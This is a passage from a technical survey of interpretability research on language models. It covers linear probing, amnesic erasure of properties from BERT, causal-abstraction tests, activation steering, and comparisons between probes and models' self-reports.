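The researchers filtered the data by tense using a rule that agreed with existing labels on only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense verbs probably remained. They also never altered the vectors. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still react to a present-tense verb, so the experiment shows that the task didn't require tense, but not that the network didn't use it.

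Their synthetic task suggests one reason why networks keep such information. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the "c", but less accurately in smaller encoders, which did the main task just as well. A large encoder may have enough spare capacity to keep information it doesn't need.

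### Erasing a property and measuring the effect

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) do look at the network's output. They erase a property from BERT's vectors and measure how well BERT can still predict words. To erase it, they train a linear classifier for the property and delete the part of each vector that the classifier reads. For a classifier with a single weight vector w, this means replacing h with

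h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every token, so the classifier gives every token the same score. A new classifier might still decode the property from other directions, so they repeat the process until a newly trained classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, its word predictions were 94% accurate, because in this experiment it could see the words it had to predict.

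| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
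| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detect phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than guessing does, yet erasing the boundary information doesn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers that accuracy by 32 points, while deleting as many random directions lowers it by fewer than five. The loss was concentrated in grammatical words. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing part of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

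Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels also matter for word prediction, but their control gives little support for this. Deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing the labels, and when the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases. They also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties and deleted very different numbers of directions for each.

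The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the words are hidden from BERT. When they were hidden, erasing information about phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a word from its context.

The main worry about this method is that it can delete too much or too little. A classifier for part of speech uses anything that correlates with part of speech, so deleting its directions can damage other information. To check, Elazar and colleagues added the correct tag to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. Accuracy with the 12 tags rose to 97%, above the original 94%. But adding the correct tag can conceal other damage. When words were hidden, accuracy was 57.0% before erasure and 66.5% after erasure with the correct tag added, because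 the tag gave BERT new information about the hidden word.

Erasure can also be incomplete, because it removes only what a linear classifier can find. When part of speech was erased at any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of the property, presumably from information that remained in nonlinear form. So if an erasure has no effect, the network may ignore the property, or the property may have survived.

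### Where BERT uses grammatical number

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that is impossible without the subject's grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT does this well, so it must use the subject's number, and the remaining questions are where and in what form.

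They used the same method to erase number from either the noun's vector or the hidden verb's. Directions learned from nouns did little harm when deleted from the verb's vector, and vice versa, so BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. This also suggests that the deletions did little general damage.

A single linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered number almost perfectly. But deleting the directions it used affected agreement mainly when they were deleted at the noun, and hardly at all when they were deleted at the verb. Even a near-perfect probe can therefore read directions that the network doesn't rely on at the position being probed.

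The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. Erasing number from the noun did harm only up to layer 8, and erasing it from the verb did harm only in the last few layers, even though a probe could read number almost perfectly from the hidden verb by the middle layers. If number is erased from the verb in those middle layers, BERT can presumably recover it from the noun or other words, so an erasure can also be harmless because the network has another copy.

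Most of the information from the noun seems to reach the verb indirectly, through other words. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun across several layers lowered agreement accuracy by about 10%, while blocking every word's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40%. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect.

Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. That is true for an ideal observer, but they measured extractability with linear probes, and a network can use information that a linear probe cannot extract, as the toy network that computes a xor b shows.

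### Why causal tests need limits too

Erasure assumes that the property lies along linear directions. In their work on causal abstraction, Sutter and colleagues studied a causal test without this assumption. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, replaces part of the first run's activations with the corresponding part from the second, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Instead of swapping neurons directly, the researcher can use a reversible map φ to convert the activations to new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

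If φ can be any reversible function, it can do all the work:

1. Different inputs produce different activations, so φ can identify each input from its activations.
2. The swapped coordinates can therefore carry everything needed to determine the algorithm's output.
3. For every possible output, some activation at that layer makes the network produce it, so φ⁻¹ can supply that activation.

The test then succeeds whatever the network normally computes.

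Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia language models. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, the model should continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The 410-million-parameter model began to do this at about training step 3,000. With a large nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm fit almost perfectly at every stage of training, whereas with a linear map, the fit improved roughly as the model's accuracy did.

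That looks like a good reason to prefer linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself. They recommend choosing the map case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding.

In practice, testing on new data reveals some of the trivial successes. The map fit poorly when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. A causal test with a flexible map therefore needs the same safeguards as a flexible probe, even though it measures the network's output.

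A decoder can also be built from the network itself, without labels. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) applied one such decoder, the Jacobian lens, to GPT-OSS-20B while the model reasoned about its next move through a grid. The lens estimates how activations at one layer affect the final layer on average and converts the result into word probabilities. At layer 15, it identified the direction with 26.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 25%, while a trained linear probe reached 80.0%. The network might transform the information in later layers in ways that an average misses, or it might not use the information at all. Dimofte and colleagues therefore treat the probe's score only as a measure of decodability.

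### Decodable errors that steering did not correct

If a probe can recognise an error from a model's activations, shifting the activations in the opposite direction might correct it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, using medical exam questions. Liu targeted "overthinking", defined as a wrong answer to a question the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

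Liu then added fixed vectors to the activations while the model was answering. None of the 29 set-ups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The interventions were strong enough to affect the model's answers, since 38–56% of them changed in the set-ups Liu examined more closely. A similar intervention changed whether the model refused requests.

This is evidence against one family of corrections, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. But the overthinking direction largely coincides with the one that separates right from wrong answers in general, so deleting it may have damaged other reasoning. Liu acknowledges that correct reasoning might also require this direction.

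Timing may explain part of the failure. The probe read the last token of the finished answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%, where chance is 50%. The later signal could be a trace of a mistake the model had already made, so changing it wouldn't necessarily undo the mistake.

A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so some of the errors were correctable. But as with fine-tuning, the training may have added new information instead of bringing out information the model already had.

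### Probes compared with asking the model

Two studies from 2026 compared probes with the model's own answers and reached opposite results. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| What to predict | Simple baseline | Best probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly a narrator stressed each word | 62.0 | 66.7 | 58.6 with no examples, 62.0 with 500 |
| Which ingredients the model's recipe would omit | 77.4 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

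The first row is from *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*. A program calculated the labels, which have three levels, from the pitch, loudness and timing of audiobook recordings. The probe trained on about two million labelled words, while the model, Qwen3.8 27B, had at most 500 labelled sentences in its prompt.

The researchers argue that this is fair because the labels only calibrate the probe and don't train the model. As a control, they trained a probe on the embedding layer with the same labels, and it scored 3.8 points lower. That comparison is fair and supports their claim about the contextual vectors.

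The comparison with prompting shows only that a trained probe extracts more than these prompts do. Another prompt might do better, and the model may still use the information when it predicts text. The probe could learn from examples how the program assigns stress levels, while the prompted model had to work it out from instructions and far fewer examples. Misplaced boundaries between the levels are not the main problem, since recalibrating the model's answers raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Asking the model which words a narrator would read longest and loudest didn't help either.

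The model's answers also contained some contextual information. For words that narrators stressed in some sentences but not in others, the AUROC was 0.63 for the prompted model with 500 examples, 0.69 for the probe, and 0.52 for the probe on the embedding layer.

The second row is from *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted which of these ingredients would be missing from the recipe. Asking the model which ingredients it would use gave better predictions than any probe.

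Here the probes had the advantage of training on 900 labelled dishes and still did worse than the model's answer, so unequal access to labels can't explain the result. But the model's answer came from running the whole network for many tokens, while each probe read a single vector from before the recipe began. The comparison shows that the model can produce the information when asked, but it doesn't show that the activations lack it.

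It is less clear whether the information concerns the learned constraint. A Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce however the model was trained, and the probe beat the baseline only for soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use varied most between dishes. The figures are also hard to reconcile with successful fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models supposedly left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time, but garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in the probe test.

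The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Agarwal asked what a traditional chef would use that the model would avoid, models fine-tuned on compliant recipes named an average of 0.16 of the five ingredients, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. A failed self-report may therefore reflect the question's wording more than the model's ability to report.

### When decodability is enough

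Someone building a detector may not need to know whether the model uses what the detector reads. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct and had the model abstain when the probe's score was low. Answering only the 60% of questions with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Fixed steering using the same activations had not helped correct the answers. Similarly, a small classifier that marks emphasis for speech synthesis better than a prompt does is useful whatever role emphasis plays inside the model.

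Like Hewitt, the researchers behind *Probing the Probing Paradigm* also consider probes informative when people will reuse a model's representations for other tasks.

A detector still has to outperform the alternatives. On the test questions, Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures from a single run of the model. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.635, but including that request in the prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers by 5.7 points.

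Whether the model uses the information may also affect how long a detector keeps working. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers generated the same way as its training data, but 0.610 on the test questions. Liu attributes the drop mainly to a change in how randomly the model chose its words. Further training can cause a more complete failure. In the first toy network, it could erase the copy c without changing the output, and a detector that relied on c would stop working.
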